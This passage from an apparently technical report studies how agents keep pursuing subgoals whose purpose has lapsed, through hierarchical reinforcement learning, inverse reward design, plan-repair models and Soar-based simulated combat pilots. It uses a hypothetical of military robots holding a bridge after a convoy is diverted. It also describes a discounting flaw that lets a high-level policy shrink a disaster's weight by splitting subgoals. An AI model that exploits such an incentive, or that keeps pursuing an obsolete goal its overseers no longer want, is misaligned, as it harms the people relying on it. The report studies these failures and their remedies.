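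In learned systems, the benefit varied a good deal. Liu and Jing took trained HAC agents and, without retraining them, made the high level choose a new subgoal at every step. In a randomised task for a simulated walking robot, the success rate rose from 49.1 to 72.1 per cent. In three other tasks it rose by 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points, and in two of these the gain was smaller than the typical variation between training runs.

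They also used a grid of four rooms where each move had a one-in-three chance of being replaced by a random one. Agents with eight options needed 28.9 steps on average when they finished each option and 23.4 when they could switch at any time. Agents that had also trained for switching needed 16.8. When the random event could instead move the agent to any part of the grid, the averages were 131.3, 104.8 and 69.1 steps, in the same order.

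However, agents that chose again at every step from the start of training did poorly. Following a subtask through takes a learner to states it would seldom reach if it chose again at every step. The best results came from agents that kept to their subtasks while gathering experience, but used that experience to learn a policy that could switch subtasks at any step.

Liu and Jing prove that reconsidering the choice of subtask at every step is best for a two-level hierarchy, provided the high-level policy is already optimal for the way it was trained to act. Deeper hierarchies need a further condition on which subtasks each level can call. Without it, interrupting the lower levels can make performance worse, because they may be pursuing different rewards from the level that interrupts them. The brigade, its robots and the supply vehicles make up at least three levels, so the two-level result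 would not be enough to determine how often the brigade should step in.

An agent that switches at every slight change in its estimates may also waste effort. *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues, 2022) replaces a subgoal only when the new choice is markedly different. At each step, the high-level policy works out which subgoal it would choose now, reusing the random number from its original choice so that chance alone does not change the answer. The agent then applies one of two tests. One ends the current subgoal if its estimated value and that of the new subgoal differ by more than half the usual spread of such values. The other ends it if the new subgoal would send the agent in a markedly different direction or at a different speed.

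Bortkiewicz and colleagues added this check to HiTS and tested both versions on seven simulated tasks. The version with the check had a higher success rate on four tasks and the same rate on one. The gains were clear in two tasks that the researchers had made unpredictable. In one, the drawbridge opened after 400, 500 or 600 steps, so the agent could not learn a fixed schedule for the ship. In the other, moving platforms could freeze without warning. The researchers also ran trained agents through 500 episodes each and measured how long after each surprise the agent dropped its subgoal. At the drawbridge, many of the subgoal changes came within 100 steps of the bridge starting to move, and the bridge took 63 steps to open far enough for the ship. These delays do not measure how often the agents dropped subgoals that were still useful.

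Bortkiewicz and colleagues also had to correct a flaw in how the high level weighed future rewards. Learning agents commonly multiply a later reward by a factor *γ* below 1 for each unit of delay. In many hierarchical systems, that unit is one subgoal rather than one time step. A disaster *k* subgoals ahead then has weight *γ*ᵏ, so the high level can make it count for less by setting more and shorter subgoals before it. They measured the delay in time steps, which removes this incentive.

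These experiments support frequent checking, but they were run under favourable conditions. The agents had trained with the same kinds of surprise they later faced, and their high level could always observe what had changed and pass a new subgoal to the low level. At the bridge, jamming would block the new subgoal from reaching the low level.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Another approach is to have the agent treat its reward as fallible. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that designers choose a reward with particular situations in mind. The reward is therefore good evidence of what they want in those situations but weak evidence of what they want in others.

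In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on test maps of dirt and grass. The robot later reaches lava, which Alice never thought about, and drives straight into it because her reward has no penalty for lava.

The proposed remedy is for the robot to consider many rewards that Alice might have meant. Each candidate is a list of weights *w*, one for each feature of the terrain. The probability of a candidate, given the reward Alice wrote, is proportional to

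exp(*β* *w*·*φ*) *P*(*w*) / *Z*(*w*).

Here *φ* is the average amount of each feature the robot encounters on Alice's test maps under her reward, and *w*·*φ* is how good the robot's behaviour there would be if *w* were what she wanted. The number *β* is how competent the robot takes her to be, *P*(*w*) is the prior probability of *w*, and *Z*(*w*) corrects for candidates that would rate almost any behaviour highly. The test maps had no lava, so the lava weight doesn't affect *w*·*φ* or *Z*(*w*). Alice's reward therefore gives the robot no information about lava, and every possible lava weight remains as likely as it was before.

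The robot then plans for the worst case. Suppose each step loses 1 point, and the direct route takes 4 steps, one of them over lava, while the detour takes 8. If the lava weight could be −10, 0 or +10, the direct route scores −14, −4 or +6, and the detour always scores −8. The direct route averages −4, so a robot that compared averages would cross the lava. The cautious robot compares worst scores and takes the detour, because −8 is better than −14. "Cautious" here means avoiding outcomes of uncertain worth, whereas in Tileworld it meant reconsidering often.

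Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps that were 5 per cent lava. Their robots entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw measurements of the ground. The task was much harder for every method when a program first sorted each patch of ground into dirt, grass or target, because the program could label lava as the target and leave the robot with no sign that it had met anything new.

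This could help prevent the supply run through the village, which the irrelevance condition could not do. If the designers had tested the route planner only on open country, their reward would give it no information about driving through villages, and planning for the worst case would send the vehicles another way if there was one. But the planner would have to recognize the village as unfamiliar. If its map showed only "road, passable", it would have the same trouble as the robots with the sorting program.

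The method works less well for a purpose that has lapsed. Suppose that in every exercise the robots held the bridge and the convoy then crossed it. Rewarding them for holding the bridge would have produced the same behaviour as rewarding them for the convoy's crossing, so both rewards remain plausible. Once the convoy goes to the ford, the two rewards favour different actions, and the robots have good reason to be unsure which one their designers wanted. But if leaving too early is the more harmful mistake, planning for the worst case keeps them at the bridge. They would stay even if they knew for certain that the convoy had been diverted, because the designers might still have valued the bridge for its own sake.

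The choice of a safe default also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that worst-case planning works sensibly only when the robot compares each plan with some reference point. One option they considered was the robot's starting position, which makes it tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Staying put is reasonable at the edge of a lava field, but at the bridge it means carrying on with the fight.

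They acknowledge that a robot built this way would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, since both are new to it. Their method also assumes that a weighted sum of features can express what the designer wants, that the designer's mistakes follow a simple pattern, and that the robot can do a great deal of planning. They expect the most useful next step to be having the robot ask its designer questions, which the robots at the bridge could do only if the jamming stopped.

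## Repairing a plan, replacing it or giving up the goal

When shellfire closed the farm track in the bridge story, the robots' route-planning software replaced one stretch of road and kept the rest of the supply plan. Fixing only the broken part of a plan is called *plan repair*. In *full replanning*, the software would have discarded the whole plan and made a new one from the current situation. A better-informed system might have given up the bridge. Researchers have often compared repair with full replanning but have paid less attention to giving up the goal, even though a broken plan is a good occasion to ask whether the goal is still worth pursuing.

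### How much of the old plan survives

Plan stability is how much of the old plan survives in the new one. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) argued that stability is valuable in itself and compared adapting the old plan with replanning. They measured the distance between two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them, so a new plan that drops two of the old actions and adds three is at a distance of 5. They found that adapting the old plan preserved more of it than replanning did, and could also produce a new plan more efficiently.

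In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) quotes figures from DriverLog, a test domain in which drivers and trucks deliver packages. Repair changed 8.9 per cent of the actions in the first step of the original plan, while replanning changed 66.0 per cent. In some cases replanning kept as little as 15 to 20 per cent of a plan.

Repairing a plan is not guaranteed to be faster than replacing it. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that in the worst case, reusing an old plan is no more efficient than planning from scratch. Trying to keep as much of the old plan as possible can even be harder, because the planner also has to work out which parts it can keep. De Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, studied planners that keep a stored plan whole and add steps before and after it.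 They found that reuse is provably easier when the added steps can use only a small set of actions, but that limiting just the number of added steps is not enough.

In *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020) repeated the comparison with disruptions partway through a plan. Their program, SHOPFIXER, works on hierarchical plans, which divide large tasks into smaller ones and finally into single actions. While planning, it records which earlier action makes each later task possible. After a disruption, it finds the first remaining task that may no longer be possible, goes back to the larger task that contains it, and replans from there.

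They tested SHOPFIXER and a version of the 2006 planner on more than 700 problems across three domains. With both planners, repair stayed closer to the original plan than replanning did. Repair also saved SHOPFIXER much time. It saved the other planner time in only one domain, because in the other two that planner needed just a few hundredths of a second with either method.

SHOPFIXER repairs a plan only if a disruption makes one of the remaining tasks impossible. That is sensible when the only concern is whether the plan will work. But the robots can still aim, fire and fetch ammunition after the convoy is diverted to the ford, so a program of this kind could be given news of the diversion and leave the plan to hold the bridge unchanged.

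### Broken travel plans

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three strategies for fixing travel itineraries disrupted by a cancelled flight, an unavailable hotel or a closed attraction. For full replanning, a language model extracted the requirements from the traveller's request and passed them to a constraint solver, which built a new itinerary without using the old one. For plan repair, IPyHOPPER, a program that uses no language model, arranged the old itinerary as a hierarchy of tasks and replanned a small part around the failure, moving up to a larger part if that did not work. For direct editing, a language model added, replaced or deleted items in the old itinerary.

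Five hundred cases had a single disruption. A valid new itinerary existed in 375 of them, and in the other 125 a hotel requirement had become impossible to meet, so the correct response was to refuse. Another 200 cases combined two or three disruptions, and all of these had a solution. The table gives the results for IPyHOPPER and for the other strategies when they used Gemini 3.8 Flash. "Success" includes correct refusals, and "kept" is the average share of the original bookings and activities that successful revisions preserved.

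| Strategy | Success, one disruption | Kept | Success, several disruptions | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| IPyHOPPER repair | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Direct editing | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |

After a single disruption, the number of cases that replanning and repair solved differed by one in 500, but replanning made an average of between six and seven changes to an itinerary, while repair made one. In the 346 cases that both strategies solved, replanning averaged 6.8 changes and repair averaged 1.0, so the difference was not due to replanning solving harder cases.

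When several things went wrong at once, full replanning succeeded in 93.0 per cent of 200 cases, compared with 89.0 per cent for IPyHOPPER. With the other two language models that Yuan and colleagues tried, however, full replanning did worse than IPyHOPPER, succeeding in 85.5 and 84.0 per cent of these cases. The 300-second time limit also affected the result, since IPyHOPPER ran out of time in 12 of its 22 failures.

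Direct editing performed worst with multiple disruptions. With Gemini, it repaired 46 of 50 itineraries that had lost a flight and a hotel, but only 19 of 50 that had lost a flight, a hotel and an attraction. The two groups contained different itineraries, so the extra disruption may not explain the whole difference.

Recognizing an impossible request depended on the combination of model and strategy. Gemini refused all 125 impossible requests with both full replanning and direct editing, as did IPyHOPPER. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused all of them with direct editing but only 68 per cent with full replanning. Qwen 3.8 Flash refused 48 per cent with direct editing and 98.4 per cent with full replanning. A system that repairs plans well can therefore still fail to detect that no plan will work.

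*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), which examines IPyHOPPER and similar methods, lists military operations among their applications. In such operations, disruptions keep arriving while the agent acts, whereas in these travel cases the travellers had not left home, and when there were several disruptions, they all arrived together.

### What a changed plan costs other people

An agent's plan matters to others who have built their own plans around it. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) gives several reasons for keeping a new plan close to the old one. The agent may have to tell other agents what has changed and explain the changes to a human supervisor. It may also have to run more simulations to check the new actions, because its model of the world is incomplete. Separately, other agents may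 depend on particular results of the old plan. The paper calls these dependencies commitments and represents each as an optional goal with a penalty for breaking it.

Keeping a plan's actions does not reliably keep its commitments. In automated-warehouse tests, Talamadupula and colleagues found that a planner that optimized one of these measures did poorly on the others. For agents that share equipment and have made bookings, *Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) measures how far a new plan departs from the resources in the old one, instead of counting changed actions. In its experiments, repairs that kept to the original resources caused fewer failures for other agents than repairs that kept to the original actions.

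Suppose the supply vehicles at the bridge can repair their plan in two ways, each of which changes four actions. One repair uses the charging station they have already booked, while the other uses a station that a medical robot needs an hour later. Both repairs are equally stable by the 2006 measure, but only the second disrupts the medical robot's plan.

Rerouting the vehicles through the village would score well on either measure. They would still use the same equipment and deliver the same ammunition, and only a few stretches of driving would change. Neither measure counts the danger to the villagers, because they have no booking that the new route would break.

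### When to repair and when to replan

These experiments show which strategy did better in particular tests. Tewari derives a general rule for choosing among strategies, including giving up the goal. Tewari works at a venture firm that invests in artificial intelligence and may have a financial interest in the subject, but the results follow from stated assumptions and readers can check the derivations. The paper contains no new experiments with agents.

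In the model, a plan has *n* actions left, and some of them depend on earlier ones. When an action becomes impossible, the agent has to recheck that action and every later one that depends on it. The *depth* of the damage, *d*, is the share of the remaining actions it has to recheck, from 0 to 1. The three responses are worth:

- repair: *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*ᵣ(*d*) − *σδ*ᵣ(*d*)*n*
- full replanning: *V* − *c*ₚ − *σδ*ₚ*n*
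- abandoning the goal: *W*

*V* is the value of completing the best plan still available. A repaired plan is worth Δ(*d*) less, and making it takes *c*ᵣ(*d*) in computing and delay. Replanning finds the best plan but takes a fixed amount, *c*ₚ. Repair changes *δ*ᵣ(*d*)*n* actions from the old plan, and replanning changes *δ*ₚ*n*. Each changed action subtracts *σ*, the *stability price*, because other people and machines were relying on the old plan, which Bratman gave as a reason for sticking to a decision. *W* is the value of the best alternative to continuing, which might be another task or a human's decision about what to do next.

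When a plan is barely damaged, repairing it loses almost nothing and is better than replanning. Deeper damage increases every loss from repair but doesn't change the value of replanning, so if replanning becomes better at some depth, it stays better at every greater depth. The best policy is therefore to repair up to a threshold depth and replan beyond it. If replanning is worth less than *W*, the value of giving up the goal, the agent should never replan. It should repair shallow damage and give up the goal when repair is also worth less than *W*.

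In Tewari's baseline, the plan has 30 actions, *V* is 40, *W* is 20 and *σ* is 0.25. Making a new plan has a penalty of 3, and the new plan's distance from the old one is 0.8 × 30 = 24, so replanning is worth 40 − 3 − 0.25 × 24 = 31 at any depth. Carrying out a repair has a penalty of 6*d*^1.2 and loses 8*d*^1.5 in quality, and the repaired plan's distance from the old one is 0.25*d* × 30.

At depth 0.5, the three losses from repair are 2.61, 2.83 and 0.94, so repair is worth about 33.6 and the agent should choose it. At depth 0.8, the losses are 4.59, 5.72 and 1.50, so repair is worth about 28.2 and the agent should replan. The agent should switch from repairing to replanning at a depth of about 0.65. If *W* were 32 instead of 20, replanning would never be worthwhile, and the agent should repair up to a depth of about 0.59 and abandon the goal beyond that.

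How much of a plan the agent must recheck depends on how the actions are linked as well as on what has broken. Suppose a plan has *n* actions, and *R* is the number of pairs in which the later action depends on the earlier, directly or through others. If a random action breaks, the agent must recheck 1 + *R*/*n* actions on average. For a plan of 30 actions, that is 15.5 if they form a single chain and 5.5 if they form three separate chains of ten.

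With the baseline numbers, an agent with a single chain should replan if any of its first 11 actions breaks, because at least 20 of the 30 actions then need rechecking. With three chains, one broken action can affect at most ten, so the agent should always repair. A commander who wants a plan to survive disruption therefore has a reason to divide it into independent parts.

The calculation treats everything after a broken action as damaged, which overstates the harm if a substitute has the same effect. When the farm track is closed, for example, ammunition can reach the robots by another road, and nothing later in the plan has to change. Little of the plan is damaged, so repair is the better choice under the model. The software's choice would be correct by this standard unless someone had included a penalty for the danger to the village.

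### The price of changing course

Without the stability penalty, the baseline agent would switch from repair to replanning at a depth of about 0.32 instead of 0.65. Once the penalty reaches about 0.67, the agent should prefer repair at every depth, even where a new plan would otherwise be better. At a depth of 0.8, repair becomes preferable when the penalty reaches about 0.41.

If replanning takes no effort and nobody relies on the old plan, the best choice under the model is to make a new plan after every disturbance. Tewari expects language models to make agents replan more often, because they make new plans easy to produce. A designer would then have to penalize the agent for changing its plan, or other agents would be unable to predict what it would do.

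The penalty for changing a plan can become outdated. Suppose the robots use a high penalty because the convoy's drivers depend on their plan. Once the convoy goes to the ford, what happens at the bridge no longer matters to those drivers, and the penalty should fall. If it falls to zero at depth 0.5, replanning is worth 37 and repair about 34.6. Robots that still use a penalty of 0.25 will repair the plan for drivers who no longer depend on it.

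### Keeping a plan that has worn out

In the basic model, the agent responds when something breaks. Tewari also considers plans that still work but fit the situation less and less well. At each step, the agent can continue, repair the plan, replan or abandon the goal. If every revision carries a penalty, the agent should tolerate small mismatches, so it may keep a plan that it would not choose if it were starting now.

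A two-period example shows why. Suppose revising the plan loses 6 units of value, and keeping the worn plan loses a fixed amount each period. If no further disruption follows, revising early avoids two periods of loss, so the agent should keep the worn plan unless it loses more than 3 units per period. If another disruption is certain to spoil the revised plan before the second period, revising early avoids only one period of loss, so the agent should keep the worn plan unless it loses more than 6.

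Frequent disruption can therefore make an agent slower to revise its plan. In a version with no final period, Tewari found the same pattern in 22 of 25 random sets of parameters, but did not prove that it holds in general. This is compatible with the earlier calculation, in which the robots should check more often when the reason for holding the bridge is more likely to fail, because that calculation concerns checking the purpose rather than revising the plan. An agent can reasonably check its purpose often but seldom revise its methods, since finding out that the convoy has gone can end the fight for good, whereas repairing a supply plan helps little if shellfire will soon disrupt it again.

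Repairs may also make a plan harder to change. In the model, this added difficulty, called *patch debt*, grows with each repair and disappears when the agent replans. If the debt eventually outweighs the extra effort of replanning, an agent that keeps revising should make a limited number of repairs and then replan. If the debt levels off below that point, repairing indefinitely may be best. In practice, not every repair adds debt, since a good one can simplify the plan.

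An agent that rationally keeps a plan that has deteriorated can look from outside like one that has lost its purpose, because both carry on with something nobody would choose now. The rational agent continues because finishing the plan is still worth more than giving it up, so an observer needs to know what the goal is worth to tell the two apart.

### When to measure the damage

An agent often knows that something has gone wrong without knowing how far the damage extends. Finding out takes time, and Tewari shows that the information is useful only if it could change the decision. Suppose the baseline agent thinks depths of 0.5 and 0.8 are equally likely. If it doesn't check, repairing is worth about 30.9 on average and replanning 31, so it should replan. If it checks first, it can repair at 0.5 and replan at 0.8, for an average of about 32.3. Measuring the damage is therefore worthwhile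 if doing so subtracts less than about 1.3 from that average.

If the possible depths were 0.8 and 0.9, the agent would replan in either case, so measuring the depth would be wasted effort. Always replanning can be optimal in an environment that reliably produces deep damage. Even great uncertainty about the damage doesn't justify a check if all the possible depths are on the same side of the threshold.

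### When the goal is no longer worth the effort

The calculations so far assume that completing the goal is worth 40. The following extension is this report's own, not Tewari's. Suppose the purpose loses value after the agent starts, so that completing the goal is really worth 15, while the costs and the alternative stay the same.

| Value of the goal | Repair at depth 0.5 | Repair at depth 0.8 | Full replanning | Abandoning |
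|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33.6 | 28.2 | 31 | 20 |
| 15 | 8.6 | 3.2 | 6 | 20 |

The agent should now abandon the goal in every case. But if it still uses the old figure of 40, it will value repair at 33.6 when the damage has a depth of 0.5, and will choose to repair. It then gets 8.6 instead of the 20 it would have got by abandoning the goal. The error comes from the outdated figure, since the agent measured the damage and did the arithmetic correctly.

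The model includes no penalty for the disruption that abandonment causes to others, which may be unrealistic. With a penalty of 0.25 for each of the 30 dropped actions, abandoning would be worth 12.5 instead of 20, which is still more than 8.6. At depth 0.5 and with the original *W* of 20, repair is the right choice only when the goal is worth more than about 26.4.

Comparing repair with replanning will not expose the mistake, because *V* appears in both formulas and cancels out. The switch point stays near 0.65 whether the goal is worth 40, 15 or nothing. A system that only chooses between the two could choose correctly every time and still pursue a goal it should give up. Full replanning doesn't help either, because it would only produce a better supply plan for the same bridge.

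The value of a goal is also hard for the agent to observe. The agent can measure how much computation it uses and check its plan for broken actions, but Tewari treats *V* and *W* as numbers that someone assigns. A plan can still work after its goal has lost its purpose. If completing the goal is worth 15 and the alternative 20, the agent should abandon even an undamaged plan, but a program that reconsiders only after a failure would continue with it.

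Information about the purpose can be worth more than information about the damage. Suppose the agent knows that the depth is 0.5 but thinks values of 40 and 15 are equally likely. Repair is worth about 21.1 on average, slightly more than abandoning, so the agent should repair. If it could first learn the true value, it would repair at 40 and abandon at 15, for an average of about 26.8. Learning the value is therefore worth about 5.7, more than four times as much as measuring the damage in the earlier example, though the ratio depends on the numbers chosen.

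Experiments on plan repair do not test for this mistake. Fox and colleagues recognized that a plan may need replacing because its goals have changed. But in the set-up Goldman and colleagues describe, the planner receives the changed goals as part of the new problem, so it does not have to detect that an old goal no longer serves a purpose. Goldman and colleagues left goal changes out of their own tests, partly because they had no good way to measure the size of such a change. They also designed the disruptions so that every problem still had a solution. Babli and colleagues define repair as finding a way to reach the original goals from the new situation, and Yuan and colleagues state that the traveller's request remains the same.

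The results therefore measure whether a planner can still reach a goal and how much effort that takes, but not whether it can detect that the goal is no longer worth reaching. The 125 impossible travel requests come closest to testing this, since the right answer was to stop. But they cover only one of Cohen and Levesque's grounds for dropping a goal, the belief that it can never be achieved.

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's flight to a conference on the same day that the organizers cancel the conference. Other flights and hotels are available. Yuan and colleagues' scoring would count a complete new itinerary as a success and advice to stay at home as a failure. To test for subgoal drift, an experimenter would have to reverse that scoring and tell the agent both why the traveller was going and that the conference had been cancelled.

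## Simulated combat pilots that kept obsolete subtasks

Programmers who built simulated pilots for US military exercises in the 1990s found that a plan could still work after the reason for part of it had gone. In the planning experiments, by contrast, part of the plan had failed while the goal remained sound. The work on pilots is dated, but it is the closest that computer experiments have come to the robots at the bridge. People wrote the pilots' behaviour by hand as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, rather than training them on data, so a programmer could inspect a pilot's memory and find the obsolete item.

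### The enemy that fled

TacAir-Soar was a program that flew simulated fixed-wing aircraft. It ran on Soar, a general-purpose system for building rule-based agents. *Automated intelligent pilots for combat flight simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that the program flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in a 48-hour training exercise in 1997. It had more than 450 subtasks, and an aircraft could pursue a chain of more than ten at once. For example, it might turn to a new heading to get close to an enemy, and get close to attack.

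Wray and Laird (2003), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, use an intercept to show how a simulated pilot can continue a subtask after the reason for it is gone. A pilot with permission to use deadly force should attack offensively if its side has at least as many aircraft as the enemy, and defensively if it has fewer. Suppose the pilot counts two friendly aircraft and three enemy ones, and begins a defensive attack. Then one enemy aircraft flees. The sides are now equal and the pilot should switch, but its stored count still includes three enemies, so it continues the defensive attack. Other friendly pilots may expect it to be attacking offensively.

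The pilot's sensors can show that the enemy has left, but the fault lies in how the pilot stores its aircraft count. Soar automatically deletes many simple conclusions when the facts behind them change, so "enemy in range" can disappear as soon as the distance grows. The count stays in memory until a rule removes it, because each new total replaces the one it was calculated from and the pilot has to remember which aircraft it has already identified. The defensive attack's irrelevance condition is that the enemy has more aircraft, and the pilot stores this condition without monitoring it.

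The intercept is only an illustration, but Wray and Laird report that the same fault occurred in an experimental program that stacked blocks. The program was about to put a block down in a space it had recorded as empty when another block appeared there. It had no way to connect the new block with that record.

Behaviour in a full exercise is harder to interpret. *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, by Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, describes five days of training in 1998 in which TacAir-Soar flew more than 200 sorties, mainly against airfields and air defences. During the first two days its aircraft shot down more enemies than the human trainees did, but were "too busy chasing enemy aircraft to perform their primary missions". The chases may have been a case of a subgoal replacing its purpose, but they may also have been necessary, because the trainees were supposed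 to be escorting these aircraft, and when the escort failed, the aircraft had to fight their way to the target. By the end of the week the trainees had improved and TacAir-Soar almost always got through. Without a record of why each chase began and continued, we cannot tell which ones had stopped serving the mission.

### Recording what a subtask depends on

Programmers could fix the intercept with a rule that deletes the count whenever an enemy leaves. But they would need such a rule for every stored fact and every change that might affect it, across hundreds of subtasks, and they would miss some. The current manual for Soar gives the example of a robot that decides to travel a long way because its power reserves are full. If the reserves fail and no rule links the failure to the decision, the robot keeps travelling.

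Older versions of Soar offered partial protection. They recorded the facts that had led an agent to start a subtask, and ended the subtask if one of those facts changed. They did not record facts that the agent used later, while it was working on the subtask. Wray and Laird's remedy, *Dynamic Hierarchical Justification*, keeps the record up to date:

1. When an agent starts a subtask, Soar lists the higher-level facts that led to it.
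2. When the agent stores a lasting conclusion inside the subtask, such as a count, Soar traces the higher-level facts behind that conclusion and adds them to the list. It includes facts that contributed only through intermediate steps.
3. If any fact on the list changes, Soar removes the subtask, everything stored in it and all the smaller subtasks below it.
4. The agent chooses again from the current situation. It may choose the same subtask, in which case it has to repeat some of the work.

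In the intercept, the third enemy aircraft goes on the list when the pilot counts it. When that aircraft flees, Soar discards the count. The pilot counts again, finds two aircraft on each side, and attacks offensively.

Removing a whole subtask is crude because it may discard work that is still good. Soar researchers had also tried recording the reasons for each stored conclusion separately, so they could delete only the conclusions affected by a change. In a flight simulator, this at least doubled the computing time, and the records kept growing during long manoeuvres. Wray and Laird accepted some repeated work in exchange for simpler records.

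The method could end the fight at the bridge if the robots had used "the convoy will cross here" as a reason for holding it. That fact would be on the list, so Soar would remove the subtask when the robots learned of the diversion. But if "hold the bridge" were the robots' topmost task, Soar would never withdraw it, because the list contains only facts from higher levels and there is no level above the top. The designer would have to put the convoy's passage above "hold the bridge" in the hierarchy and write rules that derive the second from the first.

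### Firing every missile

Automatic withdrawal can also end a subtask too early. In the older pilots, the subtask for firing a missile was to press the button, then fly straight for a few seconds while the missile cleared the aircraft. A pilot could start this subtask only if it had no missile in the air.

Under the new method, a successful launch made that starting condition false, so Soar withdrew the subtask before the pilot could carry out the wait. As a result, the pilot never guided the missile it had just launched. It kept firing until it had used up all its missiles without success. Wray and Laird fixed this by making the wait a separate subtask that depends on a missile having just left the aircraft.

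A pilot may also need to clean up after an interruption. Wray and Laird borrow the example of a cook who has to take an injured child to hospital and should turn off the stove first. In Soar, the agent needs top-level rules that recognize half-finished work and deal with it. Robots withdrawing from the bridge would need to call back any supply vehicles still on the road. For a sequence that must not be interrupted, the designer can copy the facts it uses to the top level, where later changes will not affect them. Copying them restores the persistence that the method otherwise removes, so the designer has to decide in advance which subtasks should have it.

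### What the tests measured

Wray and Laird compared the new version of Soar with the old one on two tasks. In one, an agent had to build a tower of three blocks from each of 981 starting arrangements. The average number of decisions rose 62 per cent with the new version, from 87.1 to 141.1, because the agent kept losing subtasks and choosing them again. Average processor time still fell slightly, from 413 to 392 milliseconds. Wray and Laird attribute this mainly to rules that Soar could match more quickly, and do not expect it to hold for other tasks.

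Nothing moved in this test unless the agent moved it, so the agent had few outside changes to detect. The figures show that the extra record-keeping added an acceptable amount of overhead in a setting where it was of little use.

In the other task, two simulated aircraft flew a ten-minute patrol. The lead flew the route and intercepted an enemy, while the wing kept formation with the lead. The new pilots needed 539 rules instead of 591. The table gives averages over 43 to 56 runs for each version of each aircraft.

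| | Lead, old | Lead, new | Wing, old | Wing, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands sent to the aircraft | 109 | 143 | 1,704 | 869 |
| Rule firings | 2,438 | 2,064 | 16,540 | 6,321 |
| Processor time (milliseconds) | 1,683 | 1,030 | 12,576 | 2,175 |

The wing's large saving came mostly from no longer repeating steering commands, a side effect of changing where they were stored. The old wing stored each command inside the subtask that issued it, so two subtasks could send the same command without either detecting the repetition. Wray and Laird had to move the commands to the top level because the change of heading that followed a command would otherwise have withdrawn the subtask containing it. This move also let every subtask read the commands.

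These figures measure programming effort and computation, not how often the old pilots continued an obsolete subtask or how often the new ones dropped a useful one. The most relevant figure is the 44 rules that Wray and Laird deleted and did not have to replace. Those rules were meant to keep subtasks consistent with the levels above them. Wray and Laird also had to alter about 40 per cent of the old rules, so converting an existing system took a lot of work.

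The new pilots took 0.945 seconds on average to launch a missile once an enemy came into range, compared with 0.268 seconds for the old ones, partly because they kept correcting their aim as the situation changed. Wray and Laird found no sign that more enemies escaped as a result.

The direct evidence that the method prevents subgoal drift is a single demonstration. Wray and Laird tested both versions of the block-stacking agent on the case in which a block appears in the chosen space. The old agent failed. The new one dropped its subtask and put the block it was holding on top of the new block, which was the next step in building the tower, even though its programmers had not written a rule for blocks that move by themselves. The mechanism became part of the standard version of Soar and remains there under the name "goal dependency set".

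### Waiting for a dead scout

A pilot can respond only to changes that reach its own memory, and it may miss news that other pilots have. This happened repeatedly in 1995 and 1996 in a company of simulated attack helicopters. *Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield* (Hill, Chen and colleagues, 1997) describes how the company's missions were supposed to work. Up to eight helicopters fly to a holding area, where most wait while one or two scouts go forward to check the position from which the company will attack. If the scouts find enemy targets, they call the others forward. After the fighting, the company flies home together.

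Tambe lists nine ways in which the helicopters' teamwork broke down during demonstrations and exercises. In one, the scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. The programmers had given the scout a rule for reporting when it finished, but they had not given the others a rule to stop waiting if the scout was destroyed.

The reverse also happened when every helicopter except the scout crashed or was shot down on the way to the holding area. The scout still completed its subgoal of going forward to check the position, then waited indefinitely for the others, although none were left to join it or use the result.

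In a third case, every helicopter ran out of ammunition, but the company did not infer that its mission was over. Each pilot's own supply was only part of the evidence, and the company had no rule for combining the pilots' shortages to reach that conclusion.

A less dramatic case best fits the definition of a lapsed purpose. The company had met an enemy vehicle and needed a route around it. One pilot destroyed the vehicle with gunfire but did not tell the others, so the company planned a long detour around a threat that no longer existed.

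Tambe presents these as a small sample of the failures, roughly in the order they occurred. Nobody staged them, but they don't show how often such failures happen, because there is no count of the missions in which they could have occurred. At first the programmers added a coordination rule for each new failure, but new failures kept appearing as they added more helicopters and more complex missions.

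### Telling the team

Tambe's general remedy, STEAM, builds on the joint persistent goals described earlier and gives every pilot an explicit record of the team's current activity. It represents "wait while the scouts check the position" as one activity of the whole company, although its members do different things. The leader proposes the activity, and the others confirm it before anyone begins. If the leader gets no answer within a time limit, it repeats the message.

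These goals oblige a pilot to tell its teammates when an activity is over. For example, a pilot that sees enemy tanks on the route broadcasts that the current flight plan is over and gives the tanks' position, so that the company can evade them together.

STEAM also records how each activity depends on its members' roles. Waiting for the scouts fails if there is no scout or no one to scout for. An attack can continue while at least one helicopter can still fight. In formation flying, everyone depends on the leader. When a pilot learns that a teammate cannot perform its role, the pilot uses these relationships to work out whether the whole activity has failed.

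If a missing role has made the activity impossible, the team looks for a substitute that has the right abilities and does not already hold another essential role. The substitute announces the change and drops its less important duties. If no candidate is suitable, the team gives up the activity, which for the helicopters means returning to base.

This changes the outcome in each of the cases above. When the scout crashes and nobody can replace it, the company goes home instead of waiting. A scout that has lost its company also goes home. When pilots report that they are out of ammunition, the others can infer that no pilot is left who can attack. The pilot that destroys the vehicle tells the company that the detour is unnecessary.

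### When a message is worth sending

Constant reporting would fill the radio channel and could reveal the helicopters to an enemy. A STEAM pilot therefore announces that an activity has ended only if

*τ* × *C*ₘₜ > *C*_c.

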